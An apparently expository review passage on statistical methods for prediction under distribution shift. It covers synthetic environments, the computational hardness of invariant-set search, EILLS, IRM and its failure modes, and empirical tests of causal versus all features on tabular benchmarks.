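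A weaker assumption can limit the extra error outside the training range, but not remove it. Suppose the slope of the causal function is at most $K$ in absolute value, and new values lie at most $\delta$ outside the training range. Two such functions that agree within the range can then differ by at most $2K\delta$ at the new values. If there is also no confounding in the new environments, the worst-case error is at most $4K^2\delta^2$ above the best possible. With $K = 1$, this bound is 1 for $\delta = 0.5$ and 16 for $\delta = 2$, so it is useful only close to the training data.

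The link from the anchor to the predictors raises the same difficulty. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, even if the causal function is linear, generalisation to new anchor values is impossible when there is hidden confounding and the link can be any continuous function. With environment labels, every new hospital is a new anchor value, and its label gives no information about how far its predictors will shift. Anchor regression avoids this result by assuming a linear model and directly limiting the size and direction of the shift.

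Tests on the training data cannot check a function outside the range of those data. But an analyst can compare a new patient's measurements with that range and treat the prediction with more caution if they fall outside it.

### The environments have labels

All the methods so far either compare groups of rows labelled by hospital, experiment or period, or use an anchor variable. Many data sets come from a single source and have no such labels. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) constructs artificial environments from one distribution.

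The assumed model is $Y := g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where $g_0$ is the causal function and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the prediction $g_0(X)$. The causal function then has the same expected squared error at every level of its own prediction. We can check whether a candidate function $g$ has this property by giving some levels of its prediction more weight than others. Each set of weights defines a synthetic environment, and if the expected squared error does not depend on the prediction, it will be the same in every such environment.

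It is enough to look at the rows whose prediction is below a threshold $s$. If a quarter of the rows lie below the threshold, they should account for a quarter of the total squared error. Yang and colleagues write $R_g = (Y - g(X))^2$ and combine all thresholds into the penalty

$$T(g) = \int \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R_g\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X)\le s\}\big] - \mathbb{E}[R_g]\,P(g(X)\le s)\Big)^2\,dP_g(s),$$

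where $P_g$ is the distribution of the predictions. They then minimise $\mathbb{E}[R_g] + \lambda\,T(g)$. At $\lambda = 0$ this is least squares, and larger values of $\lambda$ force the squared error to be more even.

Other functions may also have an even squared error, so the penalty alone does not identify the causal function. In place of labelled environments, Yang and colleagues need an "orthogonality" condition, which requires every function $g$ with an even squared error to satisfy

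$$\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,\varepsilon] = 0.$$

If this condition holds, the causal function has the smallest error among all functions with an even squared error, and the method approaches it as $\lambda$ grows. We cannot test the condition with data from a single distribution. Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether the squared error is even, but a function can pass without being causal.

The condition fails when the predictors and the response are jointly normal and the least-squares fit differs from the causal function. In the graph $X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$ with normal noise and no shifts, least squares predicts $(X_1+X_2)/2$. The residual is independent of both predictors, so the mean squared error is 0.5 at every level of the prediction. The penalty is therefore zero, and the method returns the least-squares fit for every $\lambda$. In such models, the condition can hold only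 if the noise is non-normal.

Constant noise variance is also a strong assumption. For a yes-or-no response such as death, a correct predicted probability $p$ has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, which varies with $p$. The assumption therefore holds only if every patient's risk is either $q$ or $1-q$ for some fixed $q$.

Yang and colleagues' first simulation has one parent and one child of $Y$, with noise that clusters around two values. Least squares had a mean squared error of 2.86 without a shift, but between 8.93 and 13.86 under each of three changes to the child's equation. With a very large $\lambda$, the new method had an error of about 4.0 in all four cases, the same as the causal function. In a nonlinear version with a neural network, the best setting reduced the largest error over the three changes from 5.0 to 2.3, but the causal function would have had an error of about 1.

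Yang and colleagues also prove a worst-case guarantee for any finite $\lambda$, but it covers only environments that reweight rows according to their predictions. These environments don't change the distribution of $Y$ given all the predictors, so its conditional mean is still the best prediction. If the model is flexible enough to learn that mean, the guarantee alone gives little reason to depart from ordinary regression. The guarantee doesn't cover the changes to the child's equation in the simulations. The method handled those changes because it came close to the causal function, and coming close depends on the orthogonality condition.

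Yang and colleagues also used data from the same human retinal cells as the causal regularization tests, and again predicted one gene from nine others. They measured the largest error over 50 unseen gene disruptions. When the environments were labelled, they computed the penalty separately for each one.

| Labelled interventions in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG with synthetic environments |
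|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | not available | not available | 0.74 | not available |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Synthetic environments helped most when there were few real ones. With five or more labelled interventions, DRIG alone did better, and combining the two methods gave the lowest errors.

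The comparison favours the alternatives to least squares in two ways. First, Yang and colleagues chose the 50 test disruptions because a least-squares fit to the untreated cells had its largest errors there. In the earlier experiment on all 417 held-out interventions, pooled least squares usually did better than causal regularization when both used all the training cells. Second, the figures in the table are for the setting of each method that did best on the test data, which an analyst could not know in advance. With no labelled interventions, the best $\lambda$ was always the largest tried, so choosing it from the training data remains an open problem.

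### The assumptions side by side

The table compares the methods when their assumptions hold and there is enough data. The row for parents describes what invariant causal prediction would offer if it found all the parents.

| Method | Main assumptions | Changes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all parents | Fixed equation for $Y$; no hidden confounders; labelled environments that reveal every parent | Any change that leaves the equation for $Y$ alone |
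| Stabilized regression | Fixed equation for $Y$; no hidden confounders; no exact cancellation; labelled environments | Any change, except to $Y$ or to children of $Y$ that stayed the same in training |
| Anchor regression | Linear model with fixed coefficients; an observed anchor | Mean shifts in predictors, response or confounders, in directions seen in training and up to a size set by $\gamma$ |
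| DRIG | Linear model with fixed coefficients; a reference environment with the weakest interventions | Changes in mean or variance, in directions seen in training and up to a size set by $\gamma$ |
| Invariant matching | Linear model; a child of $Y$ with a stable equation; unlabelled data from the new environment | Changes in the coefficients of $Y$, and some shifts in other variables |
| Worst-case risk under partial identification | Linear model; shifts only in the predictors; a known limit on the causal coefficients | Shifts of limited size in old and new directions, with an error that grows in the new ones |
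| NILE | An exogenous variable that identifies the causal function; a straight line outside the observed range | Interventions on the predictors, including values outside that range |
| Synthetic environments | Noise independent of the causal prediction; the orthogonality condition, for recovering the causal function | Reweighting by prediction; with the causal function, any change that leaves the equation and noise of $Y$ alone |

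## Can invariant predictors be found among many variables or learned features?

Invariant causal prediction and stabilized regression test subsets of the predictors one at a time, and $d$ predictors have $2^d$ subsets. At a thousand subsets per second, a computer would test all 32,768 subsets of 15 predictors in 33 seconds. With 50 predictors there are about $1.1\times10^{15}$ subsets, which would take about 36,000 years. Screening the predictors, sampling subsets or limiting their size makes the search feasible but can miss the set we want. For example, only 20,876 subsets of 50 predictors have three members or fewer, but if the response has four parents, none of these subsets contains them all.

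A better algorithm might avoid the search. Ordinary variable selection has such algorithms: the lasso handles thousands of predictors without listing any subsets.

### A proof that the search is hard

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that no fast algorithm can find invariant sets in every data set unless P = NP. If P = NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

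The proof covers a simplified version of the task with two environments, where we know the exact covariances of the predictors and the response in each, so there is no sampling error. The problem is to decide whether some set $S$ of predictors has the same least-squares coefficients, not all zero, in both environments. Gu and colleagues show that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

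The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_3$", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. The three variables in a clause have eight true-false combinations, seven of which satisfy it. For each clause, the proof creates one predictor per satisfying combination. It then adds one extra predictor overall, so a puzzle with $k$ clauses gives $7k+1$ predictors.

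In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated and each has a covariance of 1 with the response, so every predictor in $S$ has a coefficient of 1. The covariances in the second environment allow the same coefficients only if $S$ contains the extra predictor and exactly one predictor per clause, with no contradictions between them. Such a set is a solution to the puzzle. A puzzle with 20 clauses becomes a regression problem with 141 predictors, so a fast method for finding invariant sets would also solve the puzzles quickly, even as they grew.

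Several conditions that might seem to make the problem easier don't remove the difficulty. It remains if:

- the whole conditional distribution has to be invariant, as in invariant causal prediction;
- each predictor is correlated with only a few others;
- every set that is not invariant differs clearly between the environments;
- there is at most one invariant set with non-zero coefficients (here the proof uses a randomised conversion).

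For any fixed $\epsilon > 0$, it is also hard to find an approximate solution, meaning coefficients whose predictions are within a mean squared distance of $d^{-\epsilon}/4$ of those of an invariant solution. In sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods reach a reasonable error even when they select the wrong variables.

These are worst-case results. The covariances in the proof encode logic puzzles, and hospital data are unlikely to have that structure. A fast method can still succeed on data with a more favourable structure, but it has to assume that the data have it.

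### Penalising unstable predictors

Gu and colleagues propose a method based on one such assumption. It adds a penalty to pooled least squares:

$$\frac{1}{2|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_e-\beta^\top X_e)^2\big] + \gamma\sum_{j=1}^d w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|,$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments. The weight $w_k(j)$ measures how unstable predictor $j$ is. To compute it, the method looks at all sets of at most $k$ predictors that contain $j$, measures how much the best linear prediction from each set varies between environments, and takes the smallest value. A predictor that belongs to a small invariant set gets a weight of zero and no penalty. With 50 predictors and $k=2$, there are only 1,275 sets to check.

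The method recovers the causal coefficients for large $\gamma$ if every cause belongs to an invariant set of at most $k$ predictors and any set with a misleading predictor has different coefficients in at least two environments. With $k=1$, the first condition holds if the causes are uncorrelated with each other. The first condition always holds once $k$ is at least the number of causes, but then the search may again take too long.

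One of their examples has a cause of $Y$, $X_1$, and two children of $Y$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. Both children depend equally strongly on $Y$ in the first environment and less strongly in the second, especially $X_3$. With $k=1$ the weights are 0, 1/6 and 5/12 (the paper prints 1/4 for the last, apparently a slip). Pooled regression, at $\gamma=0$, has coefficients of about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.29. As $\gamma$ rises, $X_3$ drops out at about 0.56 and $X_2$ at 3.5, leaving only the cause, with its correct coefficient of 1. Intermediate values of $\gamma$ keep some of the information in $X_2$, which helps if its relation to $Y$ changes only a little in the new environment.

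Like anchor regression, this gives a compromise between pooled and causal coefficients, but it protects against different distribution shifts. For any $\gamma$, the solution is optimal for the worst case among distributions in which the covariance of $Y$ with each predictor $j$ differs from its pooled value by at most $\gamma w_k(j)$. On climate data, the method's error was 3–4% lower than the lasso's.

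### Environment invariant least squares

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, accept the long search in return for weaker assumptions. Their method, EILLS, minimises

$$\sum_e \mathbb{E}\big[(Y_e-\beta^\top X_e)^2\big] + \gamma\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbf 1\{\beta_j\neq0\}\sum_e\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_e-\beta^\top X_e)\,X_{e,j}\big]\Big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero if, in every environment, the residual is uncorrelated with every predictor in use. This property defines a least-squares fit, so the penalty is zero exactly when the coefficient vector is the least-squares fit on the predictors it uses in each environment separately. Setting all coefficients to zero also avoids the penalty, but the first term rules that out when better invariant predictions exist.

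This works only if, for every set of predictors that contains a spurious one, the least-squares coefficients differ between at least two environments. A predictor is spurious if it is not in the true set but is correlated, in the pooled data, with the noise in the equation for $Y$. Two environments can be enough. The theory uses centred predictors, so the differences have to come from slopes or variances rather than averages.

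Fan and colleagues illustrate the condition with the graph $X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$, where $X_2 := s_eY + \varepsilon_2$ and the slope $s_e$ depends on the environment. The condition fails if $s_1 = s_2$, because the environments are then identical, and also if $s_1s_2 = 1$. With slopes of 1/2 and 2, for example, the regression of $Y$ on $X_2$ has a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments, so nothing in the data shows that $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ rather than a cause.

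Otherwise, the $\gamma$ needed to remove $X_2$ is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{s_1+s_2}{s_1-s_2}\right)^2.$$

This is 9 for slopes of 0.5 and 0.25, but 361 for slopes of 0.5 and 0.45. Because the error bound grows with $\gamma$, environments that barely differ require much more data.

With $n$ rows per environment and well-behaved data, the distance between the estimated and the true coefficients is at most of the order of

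$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n|\mathcal E|}} + \frac{d}{n}.$$

If there are few environments and many rows, the first term dominates. It is the rate that ordinary regression would reach on all $n|\mathcal E|$ rows if there were no spurious predictors. Finding which predictors are invariant therefore requires little extra data, though it can take an enormous amount of computing time.

In a simulation with two environments and 12 predictors, three of them causes and three spurious, the squared distance to the true coefficients was about 0.1 for EILLS with 200 rows per environment, but stayed near 4 for pooled regression regardless of the number of rows. Invariant causal prediction still missed causes with 1,000 rows per environment. Anchor regression gave nearly the same coefficients as pooling, even though Fan and colleagues tuned it using the true coefficients. With a very large $\gamma$, EILLS kept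 only one of the three causes because the prediction error had so little weight.

EILLS drops children of $Y$ that an intervention has changed, as Gu and colleagues point out, but it can keep the others. Its target is therefore closer to the stable blanket than to the parents of $Y$. Because the penalty contains an indicator, solving the problem exactly requires a search over subsets of predictors. A gradient-based approximation ran on problems with 70 predictors, but it is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

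### Quantiles and competing explanations

A predictor can affect a response without changing the response's mean. Suppose $Y := X + (1+W)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal and $W$ is 0 or 1. For a fixed $X$, changing $W$ from 0 to 1 does not change the mean of $Y$ but raises its 90th percentile from $X+1.28$ to $X+2.56$. A selection criterion based only on stable means therefore does not favour selecting $W$.

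Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, adapt EILLS to such cases. For a chosen quantile level $\tau$, they assume that

$$P\big(Y_e \le \beta^{*\top}X_e \mid X_e^{S^*}\big) = \tau$$

in every environment. They replace squared error with the standard loss for quantile regression, and the penalty now measures whether the event $Y_e \le \beta^\top X_e$ is related to the predictors in use. They prove that $\beta^*$ has the smallest worst-case quantile loss over distributions that preserve this relation. The method also tolerates extreme values of the response better than one based on squared error.

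The quantile loss has a kink, so Fu and Jiang smooth it over a small bandwidth $h$. This shifts the best coefficients by an amount of order $h^2$ that can differ between environments, so even the true set of predictors is only approximately invariant. They fit every subset when there are few predictors, and use the same kind of gradient approximation as EILLS when there are many. Their guarantees apply only to the exact minimum. On real biological data, the method recovered known signalling pathways and found additional effects at particular quantiles, but this doesn't test prediction in a new environment.

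Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, instead model the unstable relations explicitly. Each predictor has one of two roles. It can enter the equation for $Y$ with one coefficient that all environments share, or it can have its own equation,

$$X_{e,j} = \mu_{e,j} + \alpha_{e,j}Y_e + \text{noise},$$

with a different coefficient $\alpha_{e,j}$ in each environment. The prior forces every predictor into exactly one role, and the posterior gives the probability of each. A Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly draws each unknown given the current values of the others, explores the possible sets without listing them all.

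The shared role needs one coefficient, while the other role needs one per environment, so the model's penalty on the second role for its flexibility grows as environments are added. In a standardised setting, each further environment multiplies the odds in favour of the shared role by $\eta$, the prior scale of the unstable coefficients. With $\eta=10$ and ten environments, that factor is $10^{10}$, although enough data can outweigh it. The choice of prior could therefore matter in small samples with many environments.

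Zhang and colleagues aim for a narrower set than EILLS does, one that excludes every child of $Y$, including children whose relation to $Y$ never changes. This suits a search for causes, but leaving out a stable child can make predictions much worse, as in the earlier toy model. Their model treats the causes as uncorrelated with each other within an environment, and the fitted version treats the other predictors as unrelated to the causes once $Y$ is known. In simulations and an application to protein signalling, the method was robust and used small samples efficiently.

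### Features that a network has to learn

All these methods assume that the causes are among the measured variables, but in an image, no single pixel causes the label. In a well-known example, a classifier trained to tell cows from camels learns to use the background, because most photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal's shape would be a stable predictor, but a network has to construct it from the pixels.

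Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a way to learn such features. A network $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a simple classifier $w$ predicts the label from them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that allow the same classifier to be optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

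where $R_e$ is the prediction error in environment $e$. This is hard to optimise because the constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself and fixes $w$ at the number 1. It then penalises any environment in which rescaling the prediction would reduce the error:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w}R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big|^2\Big].$$

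Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on coloured images of handwritten digits. The label indicated whether the digit was below 5, but they flipped it at random in 25% of cases, so shape alone could predict it with at most 75% accuracy. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour disagreed with the label in 10% of cases in one training environment and 20% in the other, so colour was a better predictor than shape during training. In the test environment, it disagreed with the label in 90% of cases.

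| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 avoided most of the damage, although nobody had specified that it should ignore colour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) introduced risk extrapolation (REx), which has a similar aim. Its most common version replaces the IRM penalty with the variance of the errors $R_e$ across environments, so it favours models that predict equally well in all of them.

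### How many environments IRM needs

The IRMv1 and REx penalties can both miss an unstable predictor, even in this report's smallest model, $X_1\rightarrow Y\rightarrow X_2$. If two training environments shift $X_2$ by $+1$ and $-1$, the pooled prediction is $f = \tfrac23X_1+\tfrac13X_2$. In both environments $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY] = 4/3$, so rescaling $f$ would not reduce the error and the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The error is 0.67 in both, so the REx penalty is also zero. Both methods therefore return the pooled fit, however strong the penalty, and its error rises to 11.7 when $X_2$ is shifted by 10.

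The predictions are too high in one environment and too low in the other, but neither penalty measures that. A third environment without a shift would solve the problem here, because only a zero coefficient on $X_2$ would then satisfy either penalty exactly. In general, IRMv1 imposes one condition per environment, while EILLS imposes one for every predictor in use. This is why IRM tends to need many environments. The original theory for linear models requires at least one environment per predictor, which Fan and colleagues describe as impractical.

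Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a classification model with $d_e$ unstable features, whose averages within each class change between environments. If the features are linear functions of the input, IRM needs more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, some combination of the unstable features generally looks stable.

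For example, suppose the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and two unstable features with constant variance have means $Y$ and $3Y$ in one environment, and $3Y$ and $Y$ in another. Their sum has mean $4Y$ in both. The sum passes the test and improves the training predictions, so IRM uses it. If the means become $-Y$ and $-3Y$ in a new environment, the sum predicts the wrong class. In a third training environment with means $Y$ and $Y$, the sum would have mean $2Y$ and fail the test. A network that can extract hundreds of unstable features from images might need hundreds of environments.

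For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the IRMv1 objective. Unless the test environment resembles the training environments, this predictor behaves on almost all test inputs like one trained on the pooled data.

More environments don't always help. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) studied models that resemble the coloured-digits example but have only two binary predictors. Suppose $Y$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. $X_1$ differs from $Y$ in 10% of cases in every environment, and $X_2$ differs from $Y$ in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other. The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $0.8X_1$, with a mean squared error of 0.36.

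Another predictor equals $0.96X_1$ when $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree, and $0.29X_1$ when they disagree. With unrounded coefficients, its IRMv1 penalty is exactly zero in both environments and would remain zero for any other error rate of $X_2$. Its average training error is 0.32, so it achieves a lower IRMv1 objective than the invariant predictor, $0.8X_1$. In a new environment where $X_2$ disagrees with $Y$ in 70% of cases, this predictor's error is 0.63, compared with 0.52 for pooled training and 0.36 for the invariant predictor.

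This solution exists only if $X_1$ disagrees with $Y$ in fewer than about 14.6% of cases. In the coloured digits, shape disagrees with the label in 25% of cases, so the original test did not reveal the problem.

### Image benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared pooled training with 13 other methods on seven image benchmarks, tuning them all in the same way. Pooled training had an average accuracy of 66.6%, IRM 65.4% and REx 65.6%. The best method, CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, reached 67.5%, 0.9 percentage points above pooled training.

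Their results for coloured digits depended heavily on which data were used to choose the settings. With data from the training environments, IRM reached 52.0% accuracy and pooled training 51.5%, averaged over three choices of test environment. With data from the test environment, IRM reached 67.7% and pooled training 57.8%. Some settings made IRM ignore colour, but colour improves accuracy in the training environments, so there was no reason to choose those settings based on training data.

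These experiments are old and their networks were small by current standards, but the theoretical problem has reappeared in newer methods. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied a training objective that makes the features of each class compact and separates the classes. They used it to train a network on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. On test images with the opposite backgrounds, accuracy was 46.8% overall and only 10.9% for waterbirds on land.

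A simple model explains the failure. One feature always matches the label, and another disagrees with it with probability $\delta_e$ in environment $e$. A classifier that uses only the second feature has an error of $\delta_e$. If $\delta_e$ is 0.1% in training, the classifier's objective can be within 1% of its best value (at a coding precision of 0.5), yet its error is 99.9% in an environment where the relation reverses. Zhou and colleagues prove that requiring the same solution to be optimal in every training environment does not prevent this, because an unstable feature that is reliable in all of them can satisfy the requirement just as well as a stable one.

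### When the environment affects the response

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, drop the search for invariance. They consider cases where the environment affects the label directly, as when hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. In such cases, there are generally no image features that make the diagnosis independent of the hospital.

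Their model gives each environment its own random intercept $u_e$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,u_e] = g\big(\beta^\top f(x)+u_e\big), \qquad u_e\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $f$ is a neural network and $g$ turns the sum into a prediction, such as a probability. The training data determine $\beta$, $f$ and $\sigma$. For a new hospital the intercept is unknown, so the model averages the prediction over its distribution. Suppose that $\beta^\top f(x) = 2$ and $\sigma = 2$ in a logistic model. The probability of pneumonia is 0.88 in a hospital with an intercept of zero, but 0.78 on average over hospitals. The predicted class stays the same, but the model is less confident.

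Slavutsky and Blei report that this approach outperformed invariant-learning methods in a range of difficult tests. They aim for the best average performance over new environments from the same population, while many invariance methods are designed to limit error in the worst environment. This difference in goals may explain part of the advantage.

For linear regression with $n$ rows per environment, the random-intercept fit is the same as anchor regression with

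$$\gamma = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2+n\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance within an environment. This is always below 1, so the method gives differences between environments less weight than pooled regression does. Anchor regression with $\gamma$ above 1 gives them more.

Which direction is better depends on what changes between environments. Suppose that $Y := X_1 + u_e + \varepsilon_Y$, where $X_1$ has means of $-1$ and $+1$ in two training environments and the intercept $u_e$ is, by chance, $+0.5$ in the first and $-0.5$ in the second. The variance of $X_1$ within each environment and the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ are both 1. With many rows, the random-intercept model finds the correct slope of 1, pooled regression gives 0.75, and anchor regression with a very large $\gamma$ gives 0.5. If the mean of $X_1$ and the intercept vary by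 the same amounts in new environments, but independently of each other, the mean squared errors are 1.25, 1.38 and 1.75, respectively.

If the environment shifts a child of $Y$ instead, the ranking reverses. In the model $X_1\rightarrow Y\rightarrow X_2$ with training shifts of $\pm1$ in $X_2$, the random-intercept model treats the shifts as differences in the level of $Y$ and gives both predictors a weight of about 1/2. When $X_2$ shifts by 10 in a new environment, the random-intercept model's error is 25.5, more than twice that of pooled regression.

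## Do models built on causal features generalise better on real tabular data?

Whether causal features improve predictions in practice depends on how real environments differ. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 real data sets to compare models trained on features that probably cause the response with models trained on every available feature. Allowing for the margin of error, the models with all features were the most accurate on every data set, both in the training environments and in the new one.

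Each task is a yes-or-no prediction about a person, a hospital stay or a college. Fourteen come from TableShift, a 2023 benchmark by Gardner and colleagues for studying changes between environments (called "domains" in this literature). The other two use US surveys of medical spending and household income. The table lists six tasks. Its last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses in the new environment if it always predicts the more common answer.

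| Task | Training environments | New environment | Features: all / arguably causal / causal | Loss for a constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Respondents of other races | 25 / 17 / 4 | 4.7 |
| Hypertension | Under- or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 18 / 14 / 5 | 1.4 |
| Hospital mortality | Other or no insurance | Medicare patients | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 | 3.9 |
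| Hospital readmission | Other admission routes | Emergency room | 46 / 42 / 5 | 7.8 |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 40 / 39 / 5 | 6.4 |
| Poverty | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 / 43 / 15 | 21.6 |

### How they sorted the features

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the response and it is hard to argue that the response affects the feature. The "arguably causal" set also includes features that plausibly affect the response, and features that affect the response but may also be affected by it. "Anti-causal" features are effects of the response.

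In the diabetes task, which has 1.44 million survey respondents, the four causal features are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The arguably causal set adds 13 others, including body mass index, income, diet and exercise. Body mass index is only arguably causal because obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and stroke. The remaining two features, state and survey year, belong to none of these groups.

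Age is not among the 25 features, although the risk of diabetes rises steeply with age, so even a perfect sorting would have left out an important cause. In some tasks, the arguably causal set also contains nearly every feature, such as 39 of 40 for sepsis, so comparing it with the full set reveals little.

### Training and tuning

The models included boosted decision trees such as XGBoost, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for changing environments. The last group included IRM, REx and three other methods motivated by causality. These need at least two sufficiently large training environments, which only eight tasks have.

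For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings of each method. They chose the setting with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, so they did not use data from the new environment for tuning. They then kept the models that no other model beat on both familiar and new data. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

### Accuracy and the drop between environments

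Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as models using the smaller causal set in all 16 tasks, allowing for the margin of error. In seven tasks, models using only the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

Accuracy differs more on some tasks than on others. In the diabetes charts, accuracy in the new environment ranges only from about 82.5% to 83.5%, including the constant prediction. For predicting whether a worker earns more than $56,000, it ranges from about 60% to 80%.

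A follow-up by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), *When Shift Happens*, reports averages over several TableShift tasks for the same three feature sets. Each cell shows accuracy in the new environments, with the drop from the training environments in brackets.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% (11.3) | 76.7% (8.1) | 77.0% (8.2) |
| Neural network | 69.7% (10.8) | 73.8% (8.1) | 73.3% (10.4) |
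| Group DRO | 69.6% (11.3) | 73.5% (10.3) | 72.3% (6.1) |
| IRM | 61.2% (6.7) | 63.0% (5.3) | 64.9% (6.3) |

These averages come from random rather than tuned settings, so the table understates the accuracy each method can reach. Still, the causal set is the least accurate in every row. The arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set for the ordinary neural network and for group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst training group.

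A smaller drop in accuracy between environments would also have favoured causal features, even if their accuracy was lower. In seven tasks, Nastl and Hardt found that the drop was significantly smaller with all features. Causal features had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, and only because the model using them predicted the more common answer.

But the drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how stable a relation is, because it also depends on how common each answer is. In Reddy and colleagues' tuned results for diabetes, a neural network with all features fell from 87.7% to 83.2%, a loss of 4.4 points, while a constant prediction lost 4.7 points. The different frequency of diabetes in the new environment could therefore explain the whole drop, even if the features relate to the disease in the same way. Nastl and Hardt also repeated their comparison with balanced accuracy, which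 gives both answers equal weight, and reached the same conclusion.

### Adding effects of the response

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models using only these features predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

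This result is less surprising given that effects of the response can also be useful predictors. A child of the response whose own equation stays the same belongs in the stable blanket, and even an unstable child can improve predictions when shifts are mild. The result is therefore evidence against using only causes as predictors, but not against choosing predictors for their stability.

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for the success of the full feature set. They argue that if every environment is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true only if the weights depend on the features alone. Suppose 60% of patients with certain features have a disease, and patients without the disease are twice as common in a new hospital. Among patients with these features, the share with the disease falls to 43%, so the best prediction for them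 changes from yes to no.

### Methods that look for invariance

None of the five causally motivated learning methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks. Their accuracy usually fell between that of ordinary models trained on the causal features and that of ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The first version of Nastl and Hardt's *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024) notes one success, on the income task, where IRM's accuracy dropped very little. But IRM was still less accurate on that task than ordinary models trained on all features.

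IRM also performed poorly in Reddy and colleagues' tuned results. On the income task, its accuracy in the new environment was 60.2%, compared with 81.5% for an ordinary neural network. The reported spread between runs was zero, which suggests that IRM gave everyone the same prediction. On diabetes, its accuracy was 43% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so training had evidently failed in some runs.

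Invariant causal prediction could be run on six tasks and identified causes in only one. Its empty outputs are hard to interpret because the method returns nothing both when it rejects every set of features and when the sets it accepts have no feature in common. The samples were also very large. In the income task, the method used 121,154 rows, enough to reject a set over differences too small to matter for prediction.

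Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, infer causal graphs from patterns of independence. PC returned causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. Both classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, but Nastl and Hardt consider it an effect of diabetes. None of the three algorithms found a set of causes that did better than the arguably causal features.

These tests did not include stabilized regression or anchor regression. Invariant causal prediction is a poor substitute for them because it is not a prediction method.

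### Checks on the sorting

Experts can misclassify features, so Nastl and Hardt tried removing features from the causal set one at a time, and adding features to the arguably causal set one at a time. Their conclusions held, with one exception.

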